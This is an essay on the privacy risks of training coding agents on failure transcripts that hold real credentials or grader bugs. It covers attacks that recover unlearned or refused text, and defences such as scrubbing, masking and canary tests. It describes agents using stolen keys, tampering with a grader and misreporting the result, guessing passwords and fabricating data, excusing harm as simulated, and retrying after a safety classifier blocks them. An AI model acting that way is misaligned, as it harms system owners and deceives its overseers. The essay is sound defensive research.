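It can, if the model has learned to avoid one particular string and not just a kind of behaviour. Training may then make that string so much less likely than similar ones that its low probability reveals it. The best evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget chosen material. Outsiders have often worked out what a developer removed, and have sometimes recovered the text itself. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model trained against failure transcripts, and most of the differences between unlearning and adversarial training should make adversarial training less likely to reveal the data.

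### A hole where the key should be

Suppose the deployment key in the running example begins with a 7, and somebody shows the agent the text that normally comes just before the key. The table gives invented probabilities for the next character.

| Next character | Before training | After memorising the key as text to avoid | After learning to leave credentials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
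| 6 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| 7 (correct) | 0.028 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Each of the other 32 letters and digits | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Anything else, such as a refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.964 |

An agent that has memorised the key makes the 7 about 140 times less likely than any other character. Anyone who can see the full list of probabilities can therefore learn how the key begins, even though the agent would almost never write it. An agent that has learned the general rule makes the 7 28 times less likely than before, but it does the same to every other character, so the list reveals nothing. A developer's own tests should therefore look for strings that are abnormally unlikely compared with the alternatives, as well as strings that are abnormally likely.

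The model may learn to avoid only part of the key. If training affected only the first five characters, which would have been enough for nearly all of Roger's password pairs, about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ possibilities would remain. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker would still need two years on average to find the key.

Secrets are also harder to distinguish when many share the same context. Each of the 26 tokens began about 98 of Roger's 2,560 forbidden passwords, so no first token could stand out. Clear gaps could appear only from about the third token onwards.

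Words that training has suppressed are harder to spot in ordinary text, where words have low probabilities for many reasons. If the grader's bug depends on an unusual file name, a probability of 0.0002 for that name looks unremarkable. But if an earlier version of the agent gave it 0.02, the hundredfold fall stands out. The membership test on DPO's rejected answers used this kind of comparison, and so do some of the most effective attacks on unlearning.

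### Image classifiers in 2019 and 2020

The first evidence that adversarial training could harm privacy came from image classifiers. An attacker changes an image very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and in adversarial training the developer trains the classifier to give the right label anyway. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six such training methods and found that all six made membership inference easier.

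The effect was large on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs. When an image was equally likely to come from the training set or the test set, an attacker could tell which 57.4% of the time for an ordinary classifier and up to 75.7% of the time for an adversarially trained one. On a set of face photographs, adversarial training made the attacker's advantage over guessing up to 4.5 times as large. But on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, one method raised the attacker's accuracy only from 57.1% to 58.8%. These are worst-case figures, because Song and colleagues chose the attacker's decision threshold to maximise its accuracy.

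This happened because robustness didn't carry over to new images. One classifier resisted 96% of attacks on its training images but only 47% on others, so resisting an attack on an image was a sign that it had been trained on that image.

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, showed that robustness need not cost privacy. Under some simplifying assumptions, the risk of membership inference grows with the loss gap:

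$$\text{loss gap} = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss on new examples}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{loss on training examples}]$$

Hayes proved that adversarial training can widen or narrow this gap for a linear classifier separating two bell-shaped clusters of points. Which happens depends on how large a change the attacker may make and how many training examples there are. Experiments on CIFAR-10 also showed effects in both directions.

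These classifiers leaked information through unusually high confidence in the right label, whereas a model trained to avoid a password would leak it by giving it unusually low probability. The attacker also already had the image. The results are therefore weak evidence about passwords, but they do suggest that a failure to generalise harms both safety and privacy. If the coding agent avoids only the exact commands in its failure transcripts, it remains unsafe with other keys, and its behaviour reveals which commands it trained on.

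### Text that becomes too unfamiliar

Unlearning is closer to the engineer's problem because it lowers the probability of chosen text. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on 7-billion-parameter language models that they had fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Ideally, unlearning would leave a model like one that had never trained on the removed text.

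One method, negative preference optimisation or NPO, is roughly the rejected half of DPO on its own. With $s(x)$ again measuring how far training has moved the log-probability of a text, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, s(x)\big)\right]$$

The loss keeps falling as the text becomes less likely, so training can push the text's probability below that of text the model has never seen.

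Before unlearning, a membership test could separate the news articles to be removed almost perfectly from unseen ones, because the model predicted their text unusually well. After NPO, combined with further training on the articles to be kept, the test still scored about 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, because the model now predicted the removed articles unusually badly. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning. Researchers also use the term "Streisand effect" when removed data can be identified like this, and *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies it to unusually low confidence on such data.

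On the Harry Potter books, the same method had the opposite fault and left the text too familiar. On the news articles, only plain gradient ascent, which runs ordinary fine-tuning in reverse, came close to hiding what had been removed, but the resulting model couldn't answer questions about anything else either. *GROM* (2026), which edits the weights directly, reports a leakage score of −3.8 on the same news benchmark, compared with more than 100 for NPO. The ideal score is 0. The hole therefore seems to come from training too hard against the text, and removal doesn't have to leave one. If so, IPO should leave a shallower hole than DPO because it aims for a fixed gap between two answers, but this needs testing.

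Some developers might want a measurable gap between how likely the removed text is under the original model and under the unlearned one, because it lets a company show that it has acted on a request to delete someone's data. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) check the size of this gap. Where it is too small, they train until each token of the removed text is, on average, about 400 times less likely than under the original model. They then try to hide the gap from outsiders with a filter. The original model drafts the answers, and the filter uses the unlearned model to detect and reject any that contain removed material.

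Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods against an attacker who could see only the models' answers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 without the filter and from 0.11 to 0.15 with it. The filter greatly reduced the advantage for the worst methods but did not reduce it for the best. For one method, widening the gap raised the advantage from 0.10 to 0.30 before the filter lowered it again. They warn that somebody with the weights could in theory use the gap to extract the data that a person had asked the company to delete. They consider the risk severe for open-weight models, since nobody can make a downloader run the filter.

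### Comparing the versions before and after

The surest way to remove a text from a model is to train a new model without it, which researchers call exact unlearning. The new model contains no trace of the text, but comparing it with the old one can still reveal the removed text. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B with and without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each removed passage, or the question in a question-and-answer pair, and tried to recover the rest exactly. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

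| Removed text | Phi-1.5, old version only | Phi-1.5, both versions | Llama 2, old version only | Llama 2, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 10.1% | 22.4% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Questions about invented authors | 7.0% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | 6.9% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The attacker extracted at most 1.3% of the passages using the new versions alone. In a separate test on invented medical records, the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker extracted exact copies of 14% of the records using the old version, and 21% using both versions together.

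The attacker could have recovered most of the same text from the old version of Llama 2 alone. Access to the new version helped most when the old one had memorised a passage only moderately, because comparing the two revealed text that the old version came close to producing but did not produce on its own.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences on the Phi-1.5 news models. Adding unrelated training data to the new version, up to ten times as much as they had removed, reduced the success rate only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better, but enough noise to cancel most of the attacker's gain left the model hardly better than one without any fine-tuning.

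They also repeated the attack on models that had unlearned by being pushed away from the text, which is closer to punishment, and the gains were much smaller. On the questions about invented authors, the success rate for Phi-1.5 rose from 7.0% to 7.3% after gradient ascent and to 8.0% after NPO, compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning. This is only mildly reassuring, because both methods also roughly halved the models' scores on the data they were meant to keep. Gradient ascent combined with training on the kept data did far less damage, and the success rate rose to 9.0%. That figure is probably the most relevant, because developers don't release badly damaged models.

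An attacker with both sets of weights can also compare the weights directly. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, explain why this is informative. If unlearning makes only a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, then

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\,(g_r - \alpha\, g_f)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $g_r$ is the gradient from the data to be kept, $g_f$ is the gradient from the removed example, and $\alpha$ sets how hard the training pushes against that example. A gradient is the direction in which an example pulls the weights, and it can contain enough detail for an attacker to reconstruct the example.

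Their defence shifts the weights with almost no effect on the model's predictions, so that the difference reveals less about the missing data. It cut the attacker's advantage by up to 64% when the attacker could see only the models' outputs and by up to 92% when the attacker had the weights. They tested it on image classifiers, so its value for language models is uncertain.

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that comparing versions of a model reveals more than the original alone. Its tests included a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. In an image classifier, unlearning made many of the remaining training examples easier to identify, so removing one person's data can expose somebody else's.

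### Working out what a model refuses to discuss

Some attacks need only the text that one version of the model writes. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, looked for the questions a model had learned to refuse, whether or not it still revealed the answers. Their example is a medical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient normally but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link.

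They used DPO, NPO and a third method, LUNAR, which steers a model's activations towards those it has when it doesn't know an answer. They applied each to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, on the DUSK, PISTOL and TOFU datasets. The attacker had questions that the models could still answer, but no list of the removed questions and no earlier version of the models. In every run with a single target, the attack identified the right person or thing, or the right pair. It then reconstructed 86% of the suppressed questions on DUSK, 95% on PISTOL and 87% on TOFU. On TOFU, this took 5,000 queries, out of about 800,000 possible combinations.

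The word "reconstruct" overstates the result. A question counted as reconstructed if another language model judged it to be on the same topic as the original, and between 32% and 42% of the attacker's reconstructed questions were not in the removed set. When the models had unlearned two targets, the attack always ranked both at the top but sometimes got the number of targets wrong.

Hiding the answers well did not protect the questions. After NPO on PISTOL, the models revealed none of the suppressed answers, yet the attack found 96% of the questions. LUNAR hid the questions best, but the attack still found 78% of them on average.

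Au and colleagues discuss defences but didn't test any. They doubt that varying the wording of refusals would help much, because the attack combines evidence from many answers. Refusing more broadly would make the model less useful and might still leave a visible boundary. They would prefer a model whose behaviour on the removed material looks like its behaviour elsewhere, but nobody yet knows how to achieve this without losing something else. They also expect the same problem with other training that makes a model avoid chosen material.

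Ordinary safety training leaves this kind of trace, at least at the level of broad topics. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search that used 1,000 prompts to find 31 of the 36 topics that Tulu-3-8B's developers had trained it to refuse. Revealing that a chatbot won't discuss weapons would do little harm, but a list of the company names or file names it avoids could be far more sensitive.

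### When does adversarial training resemble unlearning?

Unlearning starts with a model that already knows the material, so training only has to teach it to avoid what it remembers. In adversarial training, the penalty would usually have to make the model memorise the material first. That is unlikely for a key that the agent has just read, and a model that hasn't memorised a particular key can't reveal it by avoiding it.

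Sometimes the model does know the secret beforehand. The key may have been on a public web page that went into pretraining, like the thousands that Truffle Security found. A developer may also have fine-tuned the agent on a corrected episode that quotes the key, then used the original episode as a negative example. If the company had already trained on the episode with the maximum reward before the engineer noticed, her low reward would partly be an attempt at unlearning. This sequence is probably less dangerous than it sounds, because the agent was copying the key, so both updates would have changed the probability of the key's characters only slightly.

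The attacks that need two versions are a realistic concern when a company releases open weights repeatedly. Suppose it publishes the coding agent in spring and an update in autumn, after training against the failures it collected over the summer. It can't recall the spring copies that people have downloaded. If the update is mostly adversarial training, the difference between the versions will reflect those failures. Months of other training would make the failures harder to pick out, but the experiment with unrelated data suggests that it wouldn't reliably hide them. Publishing separate checkpoints from before and after preference training would give attackers a much cleaner comparison.

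But in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the old versions had trained on the missing passages, and most of the recovered text came from those versions. The spring version of the agent has never encountered the key, so an attacker could only look for strings that became less likely between spring and autumn. That would work only if the autumn version had memorised the key as something to avoid. The attacker would also need to know what text comes before the key, which is plausible for a standard configuration file but unlikely for a line in the middle of a long transcript.

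If the company keeps the weights private and returns only text, attackers lose the comparison and the probabilities, unless the service used to provide probabilities and somebody saved them. They can still study what the agent avoids. This won't lead them to a random key, because Au and colleagues' method needs a list of candidates that includes the target, and nobody has such a list for 16 random characters. But a file name made of ordinary words could well be on a list. If an agent had learned to avoid the grader's bug by avoiding one file name, it might create log files under every other name and work around that one, which would give an outsider a good idea of where to look.

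## Can the secret be taken out without losing the lesson?

A developer can usually replace a real credential in a failure transcript with a fake one and keep the lesson, because an agent can learn not to use stolen keys whichever key appears in the example. Removing a vulnerability is harder, since the exploit may be most of what the agent did wrong. Cleaning a real transcript can also miss a secret. It is therefore often safer to invent a similar episode, or to build an environment where the agent can make the same mistake with made-up secrets.

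### Do the examples have to be realistic?

They should be plausible, but they needn't be real. The most direct evidence comes from *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, whose researchers used 6,615 school science questions and two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one version on correct answers and the other on wrong ones. To choose an answer to a new question, the system gave each option $a$ for the question $q$ the score

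$$\log P_{+}(a \mid q) - \log P_{-}(a \mid q)$$

where $P_{+}$ is the probability from the version trained on correct answers and $P_{-}$ is the probability from the other. An option therefore lost points if it resembled a typical wrong answer. The original model got 60% of the test questions right. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 66%, and subtracting the second version's score raised it to 81%.

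The researchers then varied the kind of wrong answer. One question asked which substance is a compound, and the correct answer was table salt. A near miss was "salt water", another option for the same question. An irrelevant answer was "reduce the energy requirements", from a different science question, and an unrelated one was "is playing the piano", from a different test. Near misses worked best, adding about 15 percentage points to the result from correct answers alone, while unrelated answers added about 4. Training on correct answers had barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, so the system had the most to gain from near misses.

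This evidence about punishment is only indirect, because the second version learned to produce wrong answers, which the system then subtracted, and the method can only choose between given options. Still, it suggests that a row of X's is a poor substitute for a key. But "salt water" is a useful example because it is plausible, and it isn't secret. An agent that finds a made-up key in the right format can't tell that it is fake until it tries it. For the coding agent, a good near miss would be an episode that matches a well-behaved one until the agent uses the key instead of reporting it.

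### Revoke the key, fix the bug or drop the episode

The engineer should revoke the deployment key before training, whatever other precautions she takes. This takes little work if the company issued the key itself. A memorised copy is then useless unless the company's secrets follow a pattern. For example, an attacker who learns that last summer's password was "Summer2026!" can make a good guess at the current one.

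For the bug, she can keep the transcript out of training until the grader has a patch. She could then train on the whole episode, including the exploit, with little risk. But the agent would go without the lesson for several weeks, and the bug would still be dangerous if other companies ran the same grader without the patch.

She could also leave the episode out of training for good. This protects even the secrets nobody has noticed, which cleaning can't do, but it fails if the same key or bug appears in another transcript she uses. If the agent can learn from other tasks to leave credentials alone, as OpenAI's test with planted flags suggests, omitting one episode does little harm. Dropping every severe failure is riskier, because the agent then trains only on the milder ones.

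### Finding the secret

Cleaning the transcript requires finding the secret, and scanners aren't reliable enough to find it on their own. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compares nine scanners on 818 code repositories. The table gives the results for three well-known ones.

| Scanner | Alerts that were real secrets | Different secrets found | Individual copies found |
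|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 31% |

The other six found between 17% and 67% of the distinct secrets. The last column matters less than it seems, because once a scanner has found one copy of a key, the engineer can search every transcript for the same string. False alarms also matter less here than in ordinary use, because the transcript still makes sense if she replaces a harmless string with another everywhere it occurs. She should therefore choose the scanner that misses the fewest secrets, though even Gitleaks missed about one in eight.

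Some scanners missed keys because they had no rule for the service that issued them. They are likely to miss a deployment key in a company's own format for the same reason. A scanner can instead look for strings that seem random, but this also works poorly. For example, "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scored slightly higher on TruffleHog's measure of randomness than a jumble of 47 letters and digits.

A scanner can also miss a key because of the text around it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from a scanner's rules and put them in different surroundings, such as a quoted string or a settings file. Her own open-source scanner detected at least 99.8% of them in each of ten settings, but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Such rules often require a key to end at a word boundary, and a final hyphen means the boundary isn't where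 the rule requires it. This affects few real keys. One common type of token ends in a hyphen about once in 64 cases, and another never does.

Gitleaks had a different fault. It missed most types of credential completely if the character after the credential wasn't on a fixed list. Agent transcripts may be especially prone to this because they mix code with terminal output and often contain stray formatting characters. Mishra's first attempt to fix her scanner's rules also broke two that had been working, so a developer should rerun all the tests after every change.

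Software has even more trouble with personal data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) includes a test of Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, on medical and legal conversations containing made-up personal details. Presidio left nearly half the place names untouched. It also removed some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth.

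### Placeholders and fresh fakes

The simplest replacement for a secret is a label such as PERSON or API_KEY. If the software finds every copy, the secret is gone, but the model may learn to write the labels. The Presidio study compared a model fine-tuned on the original conversations with one fine-tuned on the scrubbed versions, using tasks that required personal details, such as editing a patient's email to a doctor. The model trained on the scrubbed conversations left labels in its answers in 35.7% of the medical cases and 15.2% of the legal ones, while the model trained on the originals never did.

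A general quality check could easily have missed this. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical conversations. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that fine-tuning on redacted text lowered performance on standard language tasks by less than 2.2% on average. The largest drop was on a test that requires finding the answer in a passage. The task in a failure transcript is somewhat similar, because the agent has to find a string in one file and use it somewhere else.

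Labels are riskier in negative examples, where the agent could learn to leave alone only things that look like labels. The difference between a placeholder and a realistic key is easy to learn. In a test on invented strings, the classifier from Khanmohammadi and colleagues told them apart with 99.7% accuracy, relying mostly on how many digits a string had and how random it looked. Since the realistic keys in that test were invented, a made-up key can have the features that a placeholder lacks.

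The engineer should therefore replace the deployment key with a fresh random string of the same length and format. She needs to use the same fake throughout the transcript, including in encoded copies, so that the key in the agent's command still matches the one in the file. If her software generates a new fake each time the episode comes up in training, the agent has no fixed string to memorise. This takes a little programming and should leave the episode almost as realistic as before.

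Replacing secrets with fakes can still go wrong. If any copy of the real key is missed, it stays in the transcript, and an invented name or phone number may belong to a real person. In one of the break-ins described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled the fictional target's. The bug in the grader has no simple substitute, because a random string can't replace a way of cheating.

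### Did the agent read the secret or type it?

Standard training treats these two cases differently. Loss masking gives each token $x_i$ in the transcript a weight $m_i$, and supervised fine-tuning then minimises

$$-\frac{\sum_i m_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The model can still read a token with weight 0 in its context, but training doesn't directly make the model more likely to produce it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives weight 1 to the agent's reasoning, commands and answers, and weight 0 to everything its tools return. Training on tool results would teach the agent to invent them instead of calling the tool. *ReToolSQL* (2026) applies the same rule when using reinforcement learning to train an agent that queries databases, partly to keep the agent from memorising their contents.

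In the engineer's transcript, the configuration file that contains the key would therefore normally have weight 0, and the command in which the agent typed the key would have weight 1. She can also set the weight of the key's tokens in that command to 0. In DPO, she would leave those tokens out of the sum for each answer. This takes very little away from what the agent learns, because most of the penalty already falls on the tokens where it began to use the key.

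Masking is less useful for the bug. If she masks only the unusual file name, the agent's reasoning may still describe how the trick works. But masking every reference to the trick may leave little misbehaviour to punish. Masking also leaves the secret in the training files, where anyone with access can read it.

Developers now have a reason to stop masking tool output. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal sessions and gave the tools' output the same weight as the agent's own text. About 45% of the tokens, roughly 320 million, were tool output. Fine-tuning with and without masking gave similar results at first, but a difference appeared after reinforcement learning. On difficult terminal tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on tool output succeeded in 7.2% of attempts, compared with 5.6% for the one trained with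 masking. On unfamiliar code-editing tasks, the figures were 13.9% and 9.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on tool output did slightly worse than its masked counterpart on single attempts at the terminal tasks, but solved more of them when given 16 tries.

The change is a single edit to the mask, so other developers could easily adopt it. Zhang and colleagues used generated sessions, but with transcripts from live systems, the model would learn to write every key that a tool printed. They also tested ECHO, which adds a small loss for predicting tool output during reinforcement learning. If a developer applied it to the coding agent's bad episode, the agent would learn to predict the key in the configuration file while being punished for using it. Anyone who trains on tool output should replace the secrets in it first.

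Even with the usual mask, a model may retain something of text it only reads. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* examines personal details that appeared in the training inputs but not in the target answers. After fine-tuning on invented financial documents, researchers could extract 11.3% of the details, up from 10.0% before. On hospital pathology reports, total matches fell from 265 to 130, although the number of different details rose from 17 to 21. The original model could evidently guess most of these matches, and some of the invented details were as common as "John Doe". The results are relevant to masking only if the training left the inputs out of the loss, which fine-tuning software doesn't always do. They are a reason to replace a secret in tool output as well as masking it, but not a reason to expect a model to memorise a random key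 it has only read.

### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated copies is worth doing, but it shouldn't be the main protection, because at least one copy stays in the data. It can also remove useful examples. Two hundred transcripts may each show a different way of misusing the same deployment key, and deleting all but one would lose most of the lesson. Replacing the real key with a different fake one in each transcript would remove the secret and keep every example.

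It is also unclear how closely memorisation follows repetition. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports that how often a name appeared in hospital discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. The model memorised frequent names in page headers only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. But the test gave the model the first letter of each name and counted a match with any name in the dataset, so lucky guesses could have obscured the relationship.

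Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, compare removing duplicates with their own method, which masks personal data during fine-tuning. On the Enron emails, masking cut extractable personal data by about 81% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and did better than removing duplicates, though perplexity rose by 5.7%. That reduction is good for a large set of email addresses, but it is not enough if one of the remaining details is a working key.

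### Inventing the episode

A synthetic analogue keeps the structure of the real failure and replaces its details. In the engineer's version, an agent at an invented company could find a database password in an old chat log and use it to alter a test report. She doesn't need to include any of the real secrets, and she can write several hundred variations instead of relying on one transcript.

There is some evidence that invented failures work as training material. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) found in *From Threat to Tool* that training on generated harmful answers made models more robust to harmful requests while preserving their general abilities. The study used chatbot answers, so it doesn't show how well the method works for an agent that acts over several hours.

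The main risk is that the analogue stays too close to the original. If the engineer gives the transcript to a language model and asks for something similar, the model may copy a server name or invent the same kind of bug. It is safer to give the model only her own short description of the failure, such as "the agent finds a credential outside its task and uses it to tamper with its evaluation". The opposite risk is that the invented episode becomes too obvious. An agent can learn little from a file called "secret key, do not use" if real keys turn up in ordinary settings files.

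### Building the temptation into an environment

The engineer can build an environment in which the agent makes its own mistakes, instead of writing them for it. She could set up a small repository with a planted key, a toy grader and a task that the agent can't finish honestly. The only secrets in the resulting failures are ones she has put there. This takes more work than editing a transcript, and it can go wrong if the environment contains an unintended shortcut or if somebody connects it to a real system by mistake.

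Anthropic has run the closest test of this approach. It altered ordinary training tasks so that a legitimate obstacle kept the agent from finishing, and rewarded the agent only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The company then compared versions of Claude Mythos 5 on biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target was real, or explaining away a rule. Another model graded the reasoning in twelve scenarios, from 1 (best behaviour) to 10 (worst).

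| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Common starting point, partway through reinforcement learning | about 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | about 4.1 | 4 |
| Version trained with more alignment environments | about 2.8 | 2 |

The difference is large for a method that requires no real failure transcripts. But the test had only twelve scenarios, and the environments may not explain the whole gap. The released version was also trained with new penalties for asking unnecessary questions, which could plausibly make a model less willing to stop. The scores also measure the model's reasoning rather than how often it misused a credential.

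Anthropic had early versions of these environments while it was training Mythos 5, but left them out of the released model's training because it wasn't sure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and no longer believes the environments were a particular cause of laziness. A developer who drops this kind of training to avoid every possible side effect may therefore regret it later.

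Tasks that are accidentally impossible are harmful. In some of Mythos 5's computer-use tasks, a fault blocked the proper solution, and the model responded by guessing passwords, resetting other people's accounts or making up data. It sometimes justified this by reasoning that the website was only a mock-up. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of these tasks.

### Will the agent think everything is a simulation?

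If developers move their failure examples into simulations, agents may become more likely to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic suspects that this has already happened to some extent, because so much of its training happens in artificial environments. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 break-in, every run in which a model did serious harm included reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

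It is unclear how far the model's belief that the systems aren't real causes the bad behaviour and how far it serves as an excuse. Anthropic edited the original Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests its reasoning was at least partly an excuse. If so, making the training environments more realistic won't be enough. The training should penalise actions that would be harmful in a real system, even when the agent has correctly worked out that nobody will suffer.

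Training seems able to reduce the problem. In the computer-use tasks, the share of episodes in which the model excused reckless behaviour in this way fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it, and was 0.022% late in Mythos 5.1's training. The worry is a good reason to vary the environments and make them realistic, but on this evidence it doesn't justify going back to transcripts with working keys.

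### Putting the lesson in a filter

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and train a separate filter to block bad actions. The filter may memorise secrets from the transcripts, as a reward model can, but the developer doesn't have to release it. Blocking one known key requires no training, since an ordinary program can check each outgoing command against a list.

Filters for broader misbehaviour are less dependable. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a classifier checks each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic ran this classifier on the transcripts of three of the break-ins. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's break-in may have looked too much like a normal security exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.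 In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar.

A filter also doesn't change the agent's own habits, and anyone who downloads published weights can run the agent without the filter. Filters are most useful as a second layer of protection, and for details too specific or too sensitive to teach the agent.

### Cleaning the running example

Suppose the engineer has revoked the deployment key, but the grader still has the bug that makes it report a pass whenever it finds a log file with a certain name. She could clean the transcript line by line as follows.

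| Original line | What she does with it | Does it count towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The task: repair a fault in the company's code | Keeps the fault, changes the names of the company and its servers | No |
| Tool output: a settings file containing the key | Replaces the key with a fresh fake | No |
| Reasoning: the agent decides to use the key to reach the grading machine | Keeps it, with the fake if the agent quotes the key | Yes |
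| Command: the agent logs in with the key | Uses the same fake | Yes, except for the key's characters |
| Tool output: the grader's files and error messages | Replaces them with those of an invented grader | No |
| Reasoning: the agent works out that the log file will earn a pass | Rewrites it so that the agent notices it can edit the saved scores | Yes |
| Command: the agent creates the log file | Rewrites it so that the agent edits the scores | Yes |
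| Tool output: the grader reports a pass | Keeps it, in the invented grader's format | No |
| Final message: the agent says it has repaired the fault | Keeps it, without any reference to the log file | Yes |

The key takes her a few minutes, and she spends most of her time on the lines about the grader. If she deleted them, the agent would log in and receive a pass for no visible reason, so she has to invent replacements. The invented lines must fit together, and the new flaw they describe mustn't exist in the real grader. A colleague who doesn't know about the original bug should also read the result and try to guess it.

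Rewriting also has a technical drawback. The agent didn't write the new lines and may assign them low probability, so training may penalise the odd wording instead of the decision to cheat. A better approach would be to build the invented grader and run the agent against it until it cheats. The engineer would then have a transcript in the agent's own words and could generate more as needed.

Most of the lesson survives when the secret is removed. In the cleaned episode, the agent still finds a key unrelated to its task, uses it to get into a machine it shouldn't be on, changes its own result and lies about it. Training can discourage all of that without the real key or the real bug. But the cleaned episode doesn't teach the agent to avoid the log file, and the agent could discover the trick again before the patch arrives.

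She can deal with that outside the model, by having the training software discard any episode in which the log file appears. This is safer than giving those episodes the lowest reward, because a penalty tied to this one name could teach the agent the detail she has just removed.

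## How can a developer test whether a model has kept a secret?

A developer can plant made-up secrets in the training data, then check whether the trained model responds differently to them than to similar strings that were not in the data. This works well for credentials, as long as the developer looks for strings the model has become less likely to produce as well as those it has become more likely to produce. Tests for vulnerabilities are newer and take more work because they have to compare what code does as well as how it is written, and a model that passes either kind of test can still leak something.

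The engineer needs a test that can detect a small change in the probability that the trained agent produces the deployment key. Asking the agent for the key would tell her very little, since nobody would have noticed the leak in Roger's experiment by asking for a password.

### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced such a test. They add a canary to the training data, for example "The random number is 281265017", with digits drawn at random. After training, they calculate how likely the model finds each number that could have filled the gap, and sort the numbers from most to least likely. The canary's position in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

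$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $r$ is the rank.

If the canary is a four-digit code, $N$ is 10,000. When the model assigns it a higher probability than every other code, $r$ is 1 and the exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits. The exposure falls to 6.6 bits at rank 100 and to 1 bit at rank 5,000, the typical value for a model that has memorised nothing. An unmemorised canary can have high exposure by chance, but only one in 32 would reach 5 bits.

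Nobody could score all $8 \times 10^{24}$ possible deployment keys, so the engineer would have to compare a canary key with a random sample. If it came first among 10,000, she would know only that its exposure was probably around 13 bits or more, while a fully memorised key would have 83. Carlini and colleagues get round this by fitting a smooth curve to the sample's scores and extrapolating. With about a billion candidates, for which the true maximum is 30 bits, they could always extract a canary if its estimated exposure was above 33 and never if it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the maximum because the curve has no end.)

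Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low to extract. The test also works on secrets that nobody planted. Carlini and colleagues trained small models on the emails of individual Enron employees, measured the exposure of ten credit card and social security numbers in those emails, and could extract three of them.

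Canaries can also help a developer choose between training methods. In one experiment, differential privacy cut a canary's exposure from 31 to about 3, even with far too little noise for a meaningful guarantee. A developer looking only at the mathematical limit would have had no reason to expect this drop.

### Looking at both ends of the list

Ordinary exposure would miss a key that the model had memorised as something to avoid. Such a key would rank near the bottom of the list, where exposure is close to zero, so it would look even safer than a key the model had not memorised. The engineer can catch this by also counting ranks from the bottom, which replaces $r$ with $N + 1 - r$.

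| Rank among 10,000 | Exposure | Exposure counted from the bottom | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.0 | Memorised as text to write |
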